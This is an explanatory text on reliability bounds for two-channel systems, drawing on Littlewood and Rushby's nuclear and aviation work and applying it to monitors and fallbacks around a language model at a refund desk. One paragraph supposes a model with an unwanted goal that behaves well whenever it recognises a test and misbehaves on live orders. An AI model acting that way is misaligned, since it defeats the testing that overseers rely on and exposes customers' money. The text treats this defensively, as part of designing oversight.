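A fallback can do more harm than good. In the main example, this happens if the fallback breaks policy on more than about 3.2% of false alarms, or if the main system improves until it breaks policy on fewer than about 1.6 orders in 10,000 while the monitor and fallback stay the same. An operator with a very good main system therefore needs a monitor that rarely raises false alarms.

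The formula treats all violations as equally harmful. An operator can correct for this by multiplying each term by the average harm from that kind of violation. The formula also leaves out damage done before the switch and orders that the fallback handles poorly without committing a violation.

### When the fallback might be perfect

All of this depends on $s$, which takes many failures to measure. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a way to do without $s$ when one of the two systems (or "channels") is simple enough that it may have no dangerous faults.

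Their work grew out of the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. The primary channel had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. It was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary channel was hard-wired and much simpler. Either channel could shut down the reactor on its own.

Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and $q_B$ the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument is short:

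1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand.
2. If B is perfect, it never fails. So the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
3. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
4. B's perfection or imperfection was settled when engineers built it. It is a fact about the whole program, so it doesn't change the chance that A fails on the demand that happens to arrive.

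Therefore

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_A \times q_B.$$

Multiplying two failure rates is wrong because, as Eckhardt and Lee showed, a hard input makes both channels more likely to fail. Here only one of the numbers is a failure rate. The other is the probability that a program is imperfect, which doesn't depend on how hard an input is.

A channel can have bugs and still be "perfect" in this argument, provided that none of them can ever cause the critical failure. A proof of correctness is good evidence of perfection but doesn't guarantee it, because the specification behind the proof may be wrong. If the channel fails even once during the final assessment, the claim of perfection no longer holds, and Littlewood and Rushby would require engineers to replace the channel entirely.

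Nobody knows $p_A$ and $q_B$ exactly, and an assessor's doubts about the two may be linked. If A fails a test because its developers misread the requirements, the people who built B may have misread them too. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by setting aside a probability $C$ that something common to both channels is wrong, and assuming that the system then fails on every demand. The limit becomes approximately

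$$C + p_A \times q_B.$$

With $C = 10^{-5}$, $p_A = 10^{-3}$ and $q_B = 10^{-2}$, the limit is about 2 failures in 100,000 demands, fifty times better than A alone. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter on the method, uses a $q_B$ ten times smaller and gets 1.1 in 100,000. That improvement doesn't quite halve the limit, which can't fall below $C$. British nuclear assessors don't accept claims below $10^{-5}$ for common causes, so $C$ is hard to lower.

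### Alarms that nobody needed

A second channel that can shut a system down can also shut it down unnecessarily. The main channel can't cancel such a stop, so this risk comes from the second channel alone. Littlewood and Rushby analyse it separately, both for paired channels and for aircraft designs in which a simple monitor checks a complex system. For the monitor, they need two probabilities of imperfection, one for missing real failures and one for raising unnecessary alarms.

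A monitor with a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect at catching failures already reduces the risk a great deal. But if an unnecessary alarm would be dangerous, the chance that the monitor can raise one may have to be as low as one in a million. This requirement can be looser if testing shows that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise such an alarm.

American Airlines Flight 903 shows that an unnecessary alarm can be dangerous. In May 1997 the aircraft, an Airbus A300, had stalled and was rolling fast. Its monitoring software treated roll rates above 40 degrees a second as physically implausible and flagged them as a failed data connection. This triggered an automatic reset that blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover. The software worked as specified, but an implausible reading was a poor sign of a failed connection.

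Suppressing alarms can also be dangerous. In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device measured the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored that device's alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers did this to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby would have preferred to monitor how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

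### Later refinements

The most useful later result replaces exact probabilities with levels of confidence. According to Littlewood and Rushby, *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) showed that an assessor can "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that $p_A$ is below $10^{-4}$ and 90% confident that $q_B$ is below $10^{-4}$ can be at least 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million, without having to say how the two beliefs are related.

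Even high confidence in both channels can leave a high limit on the average failure probability. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which an assessor is 95% confident in a very low figure for each channel, but the limit is about 5% because the remaining 5% of doubt could cover systems that always fail. If the assessor is also certain that A fails on no more than one demand in 1,000 and that B has no more than a 10% chance of falling short, the limit drops to about 5 in a million.

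Zhao and colleagues also relax the idea of perfection. A channel is "quasi-perfect" if its failure rate is so low that it will probably never fail in service. A reactor might need its protection system twice a year for 50 years, so a failure rate of one in 10,000 would give a 99% chance of no failures in its lifetime. If $\varepsilon$ is the highest failure rate that still counts as quasi-perfect, and $q_B$ is now the chance that B does not meet that standard, the limit becomes

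$$\varepsilon(1 - q_B) + p_A q_B.$$

The change matters because tests can support a claim of quasi-perfection but not always one of perfection. A perfect program would complete a long run of tests without failing, but so would a program with a very rare fault. In the worst case, even infinitely many failure-free tests would not increase an assessor's confidence in perfection.

Tests without failures raise confidence in quasi-perfection only slowly. The table gives the upper limit on $q_B$ in an illustration by Zhao and colleagues, where quasi-perfect means failing on at most one demand in a million. They loosely based the 22% on Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which 6 of the 27 programs never failed.

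| Tests without failure | At least 22% of such programs are perfect | At least 90% are perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 4.7% |
| 100,000 | 74% | 2.5% |
| 10 million | 0.014% | 0.00013% |

Until there are millions of tests, the assessor's prior knowledge matters far more than the test results. That knowledge has to come from the program's simplicity, proofs, or a record of similar work. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* examines how the operating history of earlier, similar systems can provide it.

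### Why a language model can't use the bound

If the fallback is a language model, $q_B$ is practically 1, because nobody believes it would follow policy on every input. The bound still holds, but $p_A \times 1$ is just the main system's own failure rate, so it does not reflect any reduction in risk from the fallback.

Quasi-perfection doesn't help much, because an operator would need either millions of clean tests or a good reason to expect near-perfection before testing began. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that engineers can vouch for traditional software because they know exactly how it works, but have to treat AI components as untrusted black boxes. They expect training to leave a language model with "huge numbers of individually rare defects", the kind of fault that tests are worst at finding. For the same reason, their *Assurance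 of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) reserves the label "possibly perfect" for guards that contain no AI.

The refund desk can still use the result if every payment has to pass through the simple component, such as a few dozen lines of code that compare the destination with the original payment method. A refund then goes to the wrong card only if the model proposes it and the code has a fault. If the model proposes a wrong-card refund on one order in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the code is imperfect, the limit is one in 100,000, plus $C$.

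The same code would achieve much less as a fallback that runs only when a learned monitor triggers it. Even if it shared no failures with the main system, it would never check the tenth of violations that the monitor misses, so it has to check every payment.

$C$ is also likely to be larger for a shop than for a reactor. If there is a 1% chance that the programmers and the people who wrote the model's instructions misread the refund policy in the same way, the formula gives a bound of just over 1%, which is higher than the model's own tested failure rate. The bound is this high partly because the method assumes that a shared misunderstanding makes every order fail. Still, the bound is useful only after someone has checked the policy and the payment records very carefully.

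### Rare failures, behaviour under test and changing inputs

Testing quickly becomes impractical as the target failure rate falls. Showing that violations happen on fewer than one order in a million takes about 3 million orders without a violation, which is five years' work for a desk that handles 50,000 orders a month. Littlewood and Rushby think testing can give credible evidence for failure rates down to about one in 10,000. According to the textbook chapter, supporting a claim of one failure per 100,000 hours with 99% confidence takes nearly 500,000 failure-free hours.

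Those hours count only if the software stays exactly the same throughout, the inputs match those in future use, and the tests detect every failure. AI services rarely meet the first condition for long, because vendors keep updating their models. According to the chapter, even a small change in conditions may mean the old evidence no longer applies, because software can behave completely differently on either side of a decision point.

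Deliberate misbehaviour is harder to test for than rare failures. The calculation that turns 300 clean cases into a 1% limit assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. A model with an unwanted goal might behave well whenever it recognises a test, and then even 300,000 clean cases would put no limit on how often it misbehaves with real money. Operators can make tests harder to recognise by replaying real orders with realistic tools, or by having the fallback propose refunds on live orders without being able to pay them, but neither method proves that the model can't tell the difference. Limits on what the fallback can do are better protection against deliberate misbehaviour than any measured failure rate.

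The mix of inputs changes too. Suppose that 80% of the main system's failures are ordinary mistakes and 20% come from hostile tickets. If the fallback repeats 10% of the ordinary mistakes and 90% of the failures on hostile tickets, the overall shared-failure rate is 26%. If attackers become more active and hostile tickets come to cause 60% of the failures, the rate rises to 58%, although neither model has changed. The procedure labels each failure by kind so that an operator can use the separate rates to recalculate the total when the mix changes.

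Monitors can also go out of date. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems (2021)* lists this among the ways a monitoring arrangement can fail, along with guards so sensitive that they make the wider system unsafe. To check whether its monitor is out of date, a desk should regularly audit a random sample of orders that the monitor didn't flag. With the figures in the main example, an audit would find only about one missed violation in 10,000 such orders, so the desk should also keep planting test violations.

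### Paying for a second system or improving the first

Suppose the desk handles 50,000 orders a month, a violation costs $400, and each switch costs $2 of staff time. With the figures in the main example, the fallback prevents about 26 violations a month, which saves $10,600, and the 1,044 switches cost about $2,100. That leaves $8,500 a month for the second model, the monitor and the repeated testing.

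Halving the main system's violation rate would help almost as much, leaving 5 violations per 10,000 orders compared with 4.7, without causing false alarms or requiring handovers. If better instructions or a check on the payment method could achieve this for less than the fallback costs, the desk should do that first.

Repairing the main system and adding a fallback gives less than twice the benefit of doing only one. If the shared-failure rate stayed at 30%, halving the main system's violation rate would reduce the remaining risk from 4.7 to 2.8 in 10,000. But repairs may remove mostly failures that the fallback was already handling. If they removed only those failures, the shared-failure rate would rise to 60% and the remaining risk would fall only to 4.2 in 10,000. An operator with a fallback should therefore concentrate repairs on the failures that the two systems share, which the test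 procedure has already identified.

Hatton argued that several versions can be a better use of a fixed budget than one improved version, but an operator can't work out from past experiments how much a second system will help. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014) make this point in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, using Knight and Leveson's data. Pairs with one program from each university failed 64 times less often than an average single program, but 30 times more often than they would have if their failures were independent. If both development processes produced programs that failed 100 times less often, the pair's failure rate would be about one in 10 million if the first ratio held, or about one in a billion if the second did. There is no theory for predicting which ratio, if either, would hold.

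Popov and colleagues also warn against judging only by averages. The average is the right measure for refunds, where losses add up. For something that must never happen, such as deleting every customer's records, the right measure is the chance that it never happens during the system's whole life. If a system has a one in a million chance of doing this on each order, the chance that it happens within a year at the refund desk is 45%. Halving the chance per order lowers that to 26%, which is still far too high, so it would be better to remove the system's ability to delete records.
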